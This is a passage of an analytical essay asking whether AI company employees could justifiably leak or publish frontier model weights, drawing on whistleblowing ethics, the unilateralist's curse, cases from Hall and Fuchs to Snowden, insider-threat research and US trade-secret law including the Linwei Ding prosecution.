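Researchers have since taken the general question more seriously without accepting his view of LaMDA. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long assessed AI systems against the main scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. A year later Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that some AI systems might realistically have moral standing in the near future, and that companies should begin assessing their own models for it. Anthropic started a research programme on the subject in 2025. Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth suspect that consciousness depends on being alive and that more computing power will not produce it.

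Even someone sure that a model could suffer would have trouble rescuing it. Unlike carrying a dog out of a laboratory, copying a model leaves the original in place and creates a second one that may also suffer. Publishing the weights would let strangers run thousands of copies and treat them however they liked.

The argument is stronger if the model is threatened with deletion, because a stored copy could be revived later even if nobody runs it now. But a company can keep a copy itself. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and employees elsewhere could press for the same promise.

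### Tests for a justified disclosure

Philosophers have mostly asked when an insider may reveal information, and their answers help distinguish revealing information from releasing a model. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. An alarm tells other people about a danger so that they can respond.

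The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a widely taught test, quoted in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, for engineers worried about a product's safety. They may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. De George thought they had a duty to go public only if they also had documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a less demanding version, in which engineers need to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and their own safety. Another criterion in that version is whether disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

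Delmas set three conditions for justified leaks of classified government information. The secret must concern serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The insider should try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. The insider must also limit the harm, for example by removing names and choosing recipients with care. In Delmas's view, Edward Snowden met this last condition by working with journalists who edited the documents before publishing them.

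These writers disagree about whether a discloser must accept responsibility publicly. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* that officials who leak must identify themselves so that others can judge their motives. Bok also preferred open accusations, partly because they are fairer to the accused. Delmas accepts anonymity because whistleblowers can lose their careers and liberty, and does not require them to accept punishment. Kumar and Santoro similarly argue that an anonymous disclosure with proper evidence is better when the only alternative is silence.

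Suppose two engineers are in the same position as that safety tester. Their managers have knowingly released a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. Both engineers complained as far up as the board, but nothing changed. One gives the test report to a regulator, and the other posts the weights online with a note explaining the danger.

| Test | Giving the report to a regulator | Posting the weights online |
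|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Met: the weapon could kill many people | The danger is just as serious, but the post increases it |
| Good evidence | Met if the report is genuine and the test was sound | Specialists can test the model, but the file does not show what managers knew |
| Exhausted channels | Met: managers and the board refused to act | Not met while the regulator remains untried |
| Minimum disclosure | Met: a few pages go to one recipient | Not met: everyone can have the whole model |
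| Likely success | Plausible if the regulator has the power to intervene | Very unlikely, because nobody can withdraw the copies |
| Acceptance of responsibility | The engineer can give a name in confidence | The engineer can sign the post but can't repair the damage |

If the regulator were corrupt, the engineer who posts the weights could say that lawful channels were useless, and Delmas would then allow a leak to the press. But the engineer could leak only the report, because the weights would still spread the weapon. Delmas thought that even a deluded whistleblower poses almost no risk after trying lawful channels and taking care to limit the harm. That is plausible for documents, because an editor can cut the dangerous pages, but it doesn't apply to a model whose safeguards a stranger can remove.

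Sagar also objects that insiders have incomplete information and can't foresee everything a disclosure will cause. Kumar and Santoro reply that this is true of every choice under uncertainty, so the objection would rule out all whistleblowing. They ask instead that claims be truthful and backed by adequate evidence. Their reply works for an engineer who reports what the company did, but not for one who leaks the weights, because that engineer has to be right about what an unknown number of strangers will do with them for years.

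Sincerity can't make up for a weak justification, because a person can give up everything for a mistake. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, Walzer calls revealing official secrets a form of moral risk-taking. Kumar and Santoro suggest that disclosers pass a first test of intent when they expect to suffer more than they gain. An engineer who posts weights and expects to go to prison passes easily, but Kumar and Santoro say the test is not enough.

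### The unilateralist's curse

An engineer with access to the weights has many colleagues with the same access and much the same information. If nearly all of them think release would be wrong, the one who goes ahead is likely to be the one who has misjudged it most. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, which arises when each member of a group can act without the others' agreement and decides by estimating whether acting would serve the common good.

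Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. The average of many honest estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be above it, and further above as the group grows. The same problem arises when one person is enough to release a model, because the person with the highest estimate of the release's value decides whether it happens.

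Suppose that releasing a model would in fact do more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly judges release to be good, and let *N* be the number of people who could do it. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For 100 people with a 2 percent chance each, this gives

1 − 0.98^100 = 1 − 0.133 = 0.867, or about 87 percent.

Nevo's calculation about employees who might steal weights has the same form, but in this case all 100 people want to do good, rather than acting from greed or disloyalty, and each of them is right 98 percent of the time.

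The 87 percent figure assumes that release is actually harmful, that each person could carry it out alone, and that everyone who judges it good would act. If only one in ten of those people acted, each person's chance of releasing the model would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance that anyone did would fall to about 18 percent. If the individual chance stayed at 2 percent but the company let only 20 people copy the weights, the overall chance would be about 33 percent. The calculation also treats the mistakes as independent, but colleagues who read the same memos will tend to be right or wrong together. If they all made the same judgement, the chance would be 2 percent however many of them there were. No principled leak from a frontier developer is known, which suggests that the real figure is far below 87 percent.

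Bostrom and colleagues also let the size of the mistake vary, giving each person an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, which is clearly bad, four people are enough for about an even chance that somebody acts. Their remedy is to raise the bar for acting as the number of people grows. A person deciding alone can act on any estimate above zero, but under their assumptions each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. In practice, engineers should ask whether they would still favour release after learning that every colleague with access had decided against it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse affects people who fail to allow for it, rather than agents as such.

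Few people can do this calculation for their own convictions, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules. People can discuss the decision with each other, defer to laws and institutions, or imagine a majority vote among everyone able to act and abide by the likely result. They can "comply in action, defy in thought", following the majority while still believing it is wrong.

The imagined vote is flawed at an AI company because some of the people most worried about the technology have resigned or never applied, and many of those who remain own shares. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote confined to people able to act can be skewed, and that everyone affected may deserve a say. But the public can't form a view about a danger it has never heard of, which is again a reason to release information before releasing a model.

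A whole group can also be wrong to stay silent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that went well and forget the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. They also concede that where a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle would make the bias worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general.

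Suppose that revealing a hidden danger would be right. If each of 100 employees has a 2 percent chance of speaking up, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one does, so having many people who could act, which made a bad release likely, now helps protect the public. If confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to about 10 percent, and telling those employees to defer more to their colleagues would be bad advice.

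An engineer outside the company's leadership can't easily tell which case applies, but a wrong guess is much harder to undo after publishing the weights than after reporting to a regulator. The regulator can investigate a mistaken report and drop it, but nobody can recall a model once it has been published. Engineers who suspect that their colleagues are silent out of fear therefore have good reason to report a danger on their own, and much less reason to publish the weights on their own.

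## What do earlier insiders who acted on principle show?

Nobody has identified an employee who took a frontier model on principle, so the closest evidence comes from people who took other restricted material and gave moral reasons for it. Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs, two physicists, gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden gave government documents to journalists or activists. Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to research, copied millions of academic articles. Researchers have also studied the motives of several hundred spies and thieves, few of whom acted on principle.

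### Hall and Fuchs passed on a weapon

Hall was 18 and still at Harvard when the Manhattan Project recruited him. He worked at Los Alamos on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. By the summer of 1944 the German army was in retreat, and according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, Hall began to fear that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. That October he went to New York for his 19th birthday and looked for a Soviet agent with help from his former roommate, Saville Sax. They each found one, and Sax became the courier for Hall's information about implosion.

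Hall gave no public explanation for half a century. In a 1997 statement, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, he said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He said he had planned only one brief meeting, to tell the Soviets that the project existed. That is hard to reconcile with what he did. He described implosion to them within months and, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*, continued passing them information after the war, about the hydrogen bomb.

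Fuchs told almost the same story. He was a German communist who fled the Nazis to Britain and worked on the British bomb project before moving to Los Alamos. According to The National Archives, he volunteered his services to the Soviets in 1942 and kept supplying them with information until 1949. In the extract of his confession in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he at first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way, but "they wished to have more details and I agreed to supply them." He called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb the worst thing he had done. Later he had doubts and began to hold some information back.

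As far as historians know, neither man was aware that the other was spying. Perhaps both started small and were drawn in, which is plausible because someone who has already committed a crime for a foreign service would find it hard to refuse its next request. Or perhaps both described what they had done in the most forgiving way. An engineer who began by telling a foreign government about an unreleased model could face the same pressure to hand over more, though once the weights were gone, the engineer would have little left to withhold.

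Their punishments had little to do with how much they gave away. Fuchs received 14 years, the maximum under Britain's Official Secrets Act, and served nine. Investigators had no usable evidence against him, so his conviction rested entirely on his confession. The FBI interrogated Hall for three hours in March 1951, but he admitted nothing and prosecutors never charged him. FBI officials later explained that a trial would have revealed that the US had broken Soviet codes. According to The Nation, the more likely reason is that the Air Force was protecting Hall's brother Edward, who was designing its missiles. But the US executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whose link to atomic secrets was minor by comparison.

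Other scientists at Hall's laboratory shared his worry but acted on it differently. Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, and Joseph Rotblat resigned. Since the same belief led to an appeal, a resignation and espionage, knowing that an AI engineer is worried may not be enough to predict what they will do.

People still dispute whether Hall made the world safer. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about him, estimate that he and Fuchs together sped up the Soviet bomb by two to five years. The Nation argues that this may have prevented an American nuclear attack, and cites declassified plans for one. But governments draw up many war plans they never use, and some historians think the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's 1950 invasion of the South. Hall had expected a standoff to end in a ban on nuclear weapons, but an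 arms race followed.

### Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden passed on evidence

Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, which later studied how to secure model weights. He had helped to write the Pentagon Papers and was authorised to access a copy. In 1969 he began photocopying the 7,000-page study because he believed it showed that successive presidents had misled the public about the Vietnam War. He first offered it to members of Congress, then gave most of it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. He withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers to avoid disrupting diplomacy. When he surrendered to the authorities, he said that as a responsible citizen he could no longer help to hide the information from the public.

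Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. In 1973 the judge dismissed every charge because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) leaves him out of a database of American spies and leakers on the grounds that the government did not prosecute him. That reason is wrong, and the omission removes the best-known principled leaker from the largest set of figures on the subject.

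Manning was 22 when she copied more than 700,000 documents in Iraq and sent them to WikiLeaks. At her trial she said she had wanted to start a public debate about American wars and foreign policy. One file that had shocked her was a video of a US helicopter killing Iraqi civilians and two Reuters journalists. Herbig calls her complaint "so grandiose and so unfocused" that it looks more like youth and ego than whistleblowing. Herbig was writing for the US Defense Department, whose files Manning had leaked, but the criticism is partly fair, because nobody could have read 700,000 documents before deciding that the public should have them.

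WikiLeaks at first worked with newspapers that removed names and other dangerous details. After some months, a password became public and WikiLeaks released most of the remaining material unedited. Manning had no say in this. An engineer who gave weights to a group, trusting it to keep them safe, would take the same risk.

Snowden managed computer systems as a contractor for the National Security Agency, which gave him unusually wide access. US officials estimated that he took 1.7 million documents. He gave material to the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras, and said his only motive was "to inform the public as to that which is done in their name". He had watched the government prosecute Manning and Thomas Drake, an earlier NSA leaker, and left the country before the first articles appeared. Russia gave him asylum in 2013 and citizenship in 2022.

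Matthew Diaz, a less famous leaker, was much more selective. He was a US Navy lawyer at the Guantanamo Bay detention camp and believed the government was illegally keeping lawyers from the detainees, who had just won the right to challenge their detention in court. Early in 2005 he mailed a list of 551 detainees' names to a civil rights lawyer in New York, who suspected the list was secret and handed it to a court. Diaz could have received 24 years in prison but got six months. He still thought the detainees were being treated unlawfully, but admitted he could have objected in other ways and said he was ashamed of acting anonymously.

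### Swartz copied everything

Swartz's views come closest to the belief that AI should be free for everyone. A manifesto published under his name in 2008 called on people with access to research libraries to copy the libraries' contents and share them with the world. In 2010 and early 2011 he downloaded more than four million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. He was only partly an insider, because his Harvard fellowship gave him lawful access to JSTOR but he downloaded the articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network.

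Swartz never published the articles and never said publicly what he had meant to do with them. Prosecutors cited the manifesto as evidence that he planned to release them. But he had once analysed more than 400,000 law articles to study who paid for legal research, so he might have planned a similar study. JSTOR got its files back and did not want a prosecution, but federal prosecutors went ahead. They first announced charges carrying up to 35 years in prison and later added more. His lawyers said he could have received about six months in prison by pleading guilty. Swartz died by suicide in January 2013, before the trial, and prosecutors dropped the case.

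| Insider | Access | Reason in their own account | What they passed on, and to whom | Penalty threatened | Penalty served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | To prevent an American monopoly | Bomb design, to the Soviet Union | No charge | None |
| Fuchs | Physicist on the British and American projects | Belief in Soviet communism | Bomb design, to the Soviet Union | 14 years | 9 years |
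| Ellsberg | Analyst at RAND | To stop hiding the truth about a war | A secret history, to Congress and the press | 115 years | None; judge dismissed the case |
| Manning | Army intelligence analyst | To start a debate about American wars | Over 700,000 documents, to WikiLeaks | Life, on the gravest charge | About 7 years of a 35-year sentence |
| Snowden | Contractor managing NSA systems | To inform the public about surveillance | Secret NSA files, to journalists | 30 years on the first charges | None; lives in Russia |
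| Swartz | Harvard fellow, as a guest on MIT's network | None for this act; earlier writing on open access | Nothing; he kept the articles | 35 years at first, then more | None; died before trial |

### Hall's case is the closest to taking weights

Ellsberg leaked evidence of what a government had done, and the Pentagon Papers were useful because people read them and changed their minds about the war. Hall passed on a capability, since engineers could build from his notes whether or not the public ever heard of them. Model weights are like Hall's notes in this respect. Hall's reason also matches the argument for breaking a concentration of power, but the result fits the main objection to that argument, because the country he wanted to restrain kept its bomb and built more.

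Stolen model weights would give their recipient more than Hall gave the Soviet Union. The Soviets still needed uranium, reactors and thousands of workers, and their first nuclear test came more than four years after Hall's first meeting. Someone with a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. The Soviets also had more reason to trust Hall's information because Fuchs independently supplied much the same thing, whereas the recipient of a stolen model can check it by running it.

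The comparison is weaker with respect to who receives the material. Hall chose a single government, then an American ally, whereas an engineer who published weights could not control who received them. The plan in Swartz's manifesto is closer in that respect, but most academic articles are harmless, so his case provides little evidence about whether someone with the same beliefs would release something dangerous.

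Engineers would probably most like to resemble Ellsberg, but his example counts against taking model weights, because he released documents that proved his point and withheld those that might do harm.

### How often do insiders act on principle?

Herbig's database covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. It belongs to PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Coders read press reports, court records and books about each person and decided what their main motive was. The table shows the share of people for whom each motive was the only or main one, grouped by when they began offending.

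| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Money has clearly become a less common motive since the 1980s, but this doesn't show that conviction has replaced it. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so the category includes both people who love a foreign homeland and people who believe in a political ideal. Herbig has no separate category for conscience. She also attributes part of the category's rise to the wider range of offences that her latest study counts, such as breaking export controls and acting as a foreign government's agent.

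Herbig's earlier results show how much the answer depends on the sample. The Washington Times (2008) reported her finding that 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990 (46 percent) acted mainly from ideology or allegiance, and only 10 (27 percent) mainly for money. By 2017 the group had grown to 67, and money was a slightly more common motive. Herbig had warned in 2008 that her most recent cases were too few to reveal a trend.

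The fact that a spy was not paid is also weak evidence of principle. Of the spies who began after 1990, 68 percent received no money. Across all the years, 94 spies went unpaid, but the authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over. Only 24 of the 94 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money.

Only seven of the 209 are in the database for leaking, and they are the most relevant to a principled insider. Herbig finds that five of them objected to something they had seen at work. Five enjoyed being treated as an expert, usually by a journalist, and three of these had also objected. One was Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator who leaked wiretap transcripts because he feared an Israeli attack on Iran. He wrote a political blog and gave the transcripts to a fellow blogger. He later told the judge that he had let his idealism and "misguided patriotism"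 get ahead of him.

Mixed motives like these are common. The share of people with more than one motive rose from 35 percent in Herbig's earliest group to 67 percent in the latest. This makes it hard to say who counts as a principled insider, since vanity can help a person act on a sincere belief. One test is whether the person would have acted without the admiration or the money, but outsiders can rarely tell, and the person may not know either.

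People also revise their reasons afterwards. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, confirmed in a 2007 television interview that the agency had used waterboarding. He said then that it had produced valuable intelligence, though he thought it was probably torture. He later went to prison for revealing a covert officer's identity to a reporter, and from there described himself as a whistleblower whom the government was punishing for exposing torture. His later view may be sincere, but it can't fully explain what he did earlier. Hall wrote his statement 53 years after the event, so it needs at least as much caution.

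All these figures also leave out people who were never caught and people the government chose not to expose. The public did not learn of Hall's spying until 1995, when the government released the decoded Soviet messages that named him. The figures also depend on whom each study counts. Cato Institute (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil between 1990 and 2019, many times more than Herbig's 67, because it included foreigners and commercial espionage. Herbig's database leaves out people who are not US citizens, and AI companies employ many of them.

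### When do employees steal from companies?

Research on theft from companies is closer to an AI developer's situation, but most of the thieves studied wanted to advance their careers. Dawn Cappelli, who worked on insider threats at CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, told Silicon UK that most were technical staff who used authorised access to take what they had worked on, during normal working hours. About 65 percent already had a job with a competitor or were starting their own company, according to Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job*.

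The thefts tend to come shortly before the thief leaves. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, report that in 48 of CERT's cases, more than half of the insiders stole something within 30 days of their departure. They then estimated how many thefts a company would find by reviewing each departing employee's last two months. For this they used 26 cases with exact dates and fitted a curve in which, counting back from the last day at work, each day has a 2.049 percent chance of being the day of the final theft, if the theft has not already turned up. The chance of finding it within 60 days is then

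1 − (1 − 0.02049)^60 ≈ 0.71, or about 71 percent.

Moore and colleagues ran a simulation from the same curve and got almost exactly 70 percent. That figure is rough. In their own statistical test, the curve did not fit the 26 cases well. They also chose only cases in which the employee stole before leaving and the company found out afterwards, which excludes anyone who lost their job after being caught in the act. Every case had also reached an American court.

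A more basic problem with applying the finding to a principled insider is that Moore and colleagues assume the main harm comes after the employee has left, as when an engineer takes a design to a rival. Someone who publishes weights does the harm at once and needs no new job. Still, leaving a job ends a person's access, which can act as a deadline for people with moral motives too. Diaz, for example, mailed his list on his last day at Guantanamo.

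### The critical path, using Manning as an example

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, by Shaw and Sellers, describes four steps that lead an employee to harm their organisation: the person arrives with certain vulnerabilities, comes under stress, starts to behave in worrying ways, and then meets a poor response from the organisation. The risk grows as these build up, roughly in that order. Very few employees go through all four, and good management can still stop someone who has from doing harm.

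Manning is one of their examples. The predispositions they list for her include a history of psychological problems, bullying at school and long-standing contact with hackers. They also list gender identity disorder, a diagnosis American psychiatrists had replaced before the article appeared in 2015, partly because being transgender is not an illness. Her stresses included her parents' divorce and drinking, lost jobs and trouble in the Army. Herbig adds a break-up and the military's ban on openly gay service members, which left Manning with few people to confide in.

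The worrying behaviour began early. Her superiors recommended discharging her during basic training, and later reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video that showed the inside of a secure facility. In Iraq she reacted violently to a meeting about her performance. The Army responded poorly throughout. It sent her to Iraq against psychological advice, and after a later outburst it took away her weapon but not her access to secret files.

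Some of this sequence is out of order. Shaw and Sellers count her demotion as a warning sign, but it came in May 2010, after she had already sent WikiLeaks most of the documents. Even a perfect response to it by a manager would have come too late to prevent most of the leak.

Their table also leaves out what Manning believed. Herbig describes how Manning found evidence of corruption in the Iraqi police and grew disillusioned when her supervisor showed no interest in it. This fits the model as a poor response by the organisation, but by that Shaw and Sellers mostly mean managers who overlook misconduct or handle a dismissal badly. For a principled insider, the more important failure may be a manager who ignores a legitimate complaint.

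Fuchs is a difficult case for Shaw and Sellers's claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". He said he had kept his communism and his friendships in separate compartments, and his colleagues saw nothing wrong. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told the FBI that he had thought Fuchs completely loyal. Shaw and Sellers built their model from cases that had already been solved, and it's easy to find troubles in anyone's past once you know what they did. They acknowledged that the ability to predict who will do harm was "not well established", though researchers have kept developing the model since, according to CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*.

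### What can this predict about AI staff?

The leak cases suggest that leaks often begin with something an employee sees at work, such as a suppressed test result or a contract they think is wrong. Knowing what an employee has seen is more useful than knowing whether they have debts. But far more employees object than leak. In October 1969, the month Ellsberg started copying the Pentagon Papers, he and five RAND colleagues published a letter calling for American withdrawal from Vietnam. None of the other five is known to have leaked the study.

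Because leakers are rare, most employees who show warning signs are harmless. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which 80 percent of insiders who misused computer systems had already worried their employers through lateness, arguments or security violations. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, one of whom would take the weights, and 10 percent of the harmless ones also argue with colleagues or break minor rules. If the company watched everyone who showed these signs, it would be watching about 100 harmless people, with an 80 percent chance that the dangerous one was among those watched. The 10 percent is a guess, because Shaw and Sellers give no comparison with employees who did nothing wrong.

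People who act on principle often tell someone. Hall told Sax and Roy Glauber, a fellow Los Alamos physicist, who kept the secret when the FBI questioned him in 1966. Manning confided in a hacker, who reported her. Friends and colleagues may therefore know of a plan before any security team does, but those most likely to hear about it share the leaker's beliefs and are the least likely to report it.

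The record is worst at saying how likely such an act is, because the answer changes enormously with the comparison. About four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. If that number had been steady since 1990, and all 67 people in Herbig's latest group had held one, the known rate would be

67 ÷ (26 years × 4,000,000 people) ≈ 0.00000064 per person per year,

or about one in 1.5 million. Los Alamos gives a very different figure. Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies who worked there during the war: Hall, Fuchs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Taking 3,000 staff over two years as a round number, that is

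4 ÷ (2 years × 3,000 people) ≈ 0.0007 per person per year,

or about one in 1,500, a thousand times higher.

A frontier AI company has more in common with Los Alamos than with clearance holders in general, most of whom never handle anything that could shift the balance of power. It has few staff, they may be building something decisive, and many of them argue about whether anyone should have it. But the four spies at Los Alamos had communist sympathies at a time when the Soviet Union was an ally, and no foreign government has comparable appeal to AI engineers today. The true rate for AI staff is therefore probably well below one in 1,500, though the historical cases can't show how far below.

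## What punishment does the law threaten?

In the United States, an engineer who took a frontier model's weights would most likely be charged with stealing trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison per count. The maximum would rise to 15 years if prosecutors could prove the engineer intended or knew that the theft would help a foreign government. Actual sentences are usually much shorter. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, received just under a year for stealing AI secrets. Someone who published a model could get a much longer sentence, because federal sentences for theft depend heavily on how much money the owner lost.

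### Stealing a trade secret

To convict someone under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The information was a trade secret, so its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it.
2. It related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce.
3. The defendant knowingly took, copied, uploaded or passed it on without authorisation.
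4. The defendant intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner.
5. The defendant intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

An attempt carries the same maximum, so an engineer whom the company stopped before the file left the building could still face 10 years.

Prosecutors could probably prove all of this, except the economic benefit, against an engineer who published weights. The defence might argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Ding's lawyers argued this about Google because more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The jury still convicted him. A developer that gives only a few hundred people access to its weights has a stronger claim to secrecy than Google had.

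Good motives are not a defence. Defendants sometimes plead necessity, meaning that they broke the law to prevent something worse, but federal courts rarely accept this from people acting on conscience. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they had lawful ways to seek a change in policy. For the same reason, a court would refuse it to an engineer who had not yet gone to a regulator.

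### Publishing for no gain

The requirement of an economic benefit is the most promising defence for a principled insider, and there are two ways to read it.

Prosecutors would point out that the benefit can go to anyone except the owner, so the engineer need not profit. A company that downloads a leaked frontier model gets something it would otherwise have to pay for, and an engineer who publishes one gives it to thousands of companies. In a partial precedent from 2003, Igor Serebryany, a 19-year-old student, pleaded guilty under section 1832 after sending secret documents about DirecTV's access cards to websites used by satellite television pirates. He had come across the documents while working for a copying service and apparently made no money from them. He received probation, but because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether helping strangers watch television for free was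 an economic benefit under the law.

The defence would rely on the wording of section 1832. Prosecutors must show that the defendant either intended to injure the owner or knew the injury would happen, but for the economic benefit they must show intent. Congress presumably meant the two requirements to differ. An engineer who published weights to prove that they were dangerous might not intend any company to profit, even while knowing that some would. The Justice Department has acknowledged in its guidance that prosecutors can't use the section against someone who did not intend anybody to gain economically.

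The defence's reading of the text is the better one, but it would help only some engineers. Someone who published a model so that poor hospitals and small businesses could use it for free plainly intended an economic benefit. Someone who wanted to break a monopoly by giving the model to the monopolist's rivals probably did too. The argument is much stronger for an engineer who gave a copy to a court as evidence, or who hid one to save the model from deletion. Jurors would judge intent largely from what the engineer had written, so a public note declaring that the model belongs to everyone could become the prosecution's strongest evidence.

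### Helping a foreign government

To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent working for one. The benefit can be military or political rather than economic, and the offence requires no injury to the owner. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

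An engineer who expected to escape section 1832 might overlook the risk this creates. Anyone who publishes a frontier model knows that foreign governments can download it, and knowledge is enough under section 1831. A prosecutor could argue that a free public release is economic espionage even if nobody was meant to profit. The argument is untested and would be weak, because knowing that a government could use a file is different from knowing that it will benefit. Prosecutors have also struggled with much more conventional espionage cases. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned a 15-year-old prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A month later it lost half of the Ding case.

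### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a machine for training models, but he took no model weights.

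Accounts of how much he took differ because they cover different sets of documents. Prosecutors said he transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. But Bloomberg Government reported that the charges rested on only 105 documents, and the figure of 2,000 pages probably refers to those.

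His motive was a career in China. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

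Prosecutors sorted the documents into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, doubted the espionage verdicts. In June he accepted that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that he put off deciding whether Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. He had doubts because Ding had finished uploading the documents by April 2023, while the best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had been planning such a partnership since May 2022. They also pointed to the December download, but Chhabria said they had never told the jury that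 it was a separate theft.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) notes that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent to help a foreign state.

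The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who copied weights for one reason and later used them for another. Prosecutors would need to prove that the engineer had the required intent at the time of the act they charged. But uploading a model to a public site is a separate act from copying it, so an engineer who made a copy for safekeeping and published it a year later could not defend the upload by showing that the copying was innocent.

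Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026).

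Ding's sentence was one day short of a year, and that day may matter more than the fine. Under US immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of at least one year counts as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding is a Chinese national, and the judge may have chosen the shorter sentence for this reason. Many engineers at American AI companies are also foreign citizens, and losing the right to live in the country could be a heavier penalty for them than a short prison term.

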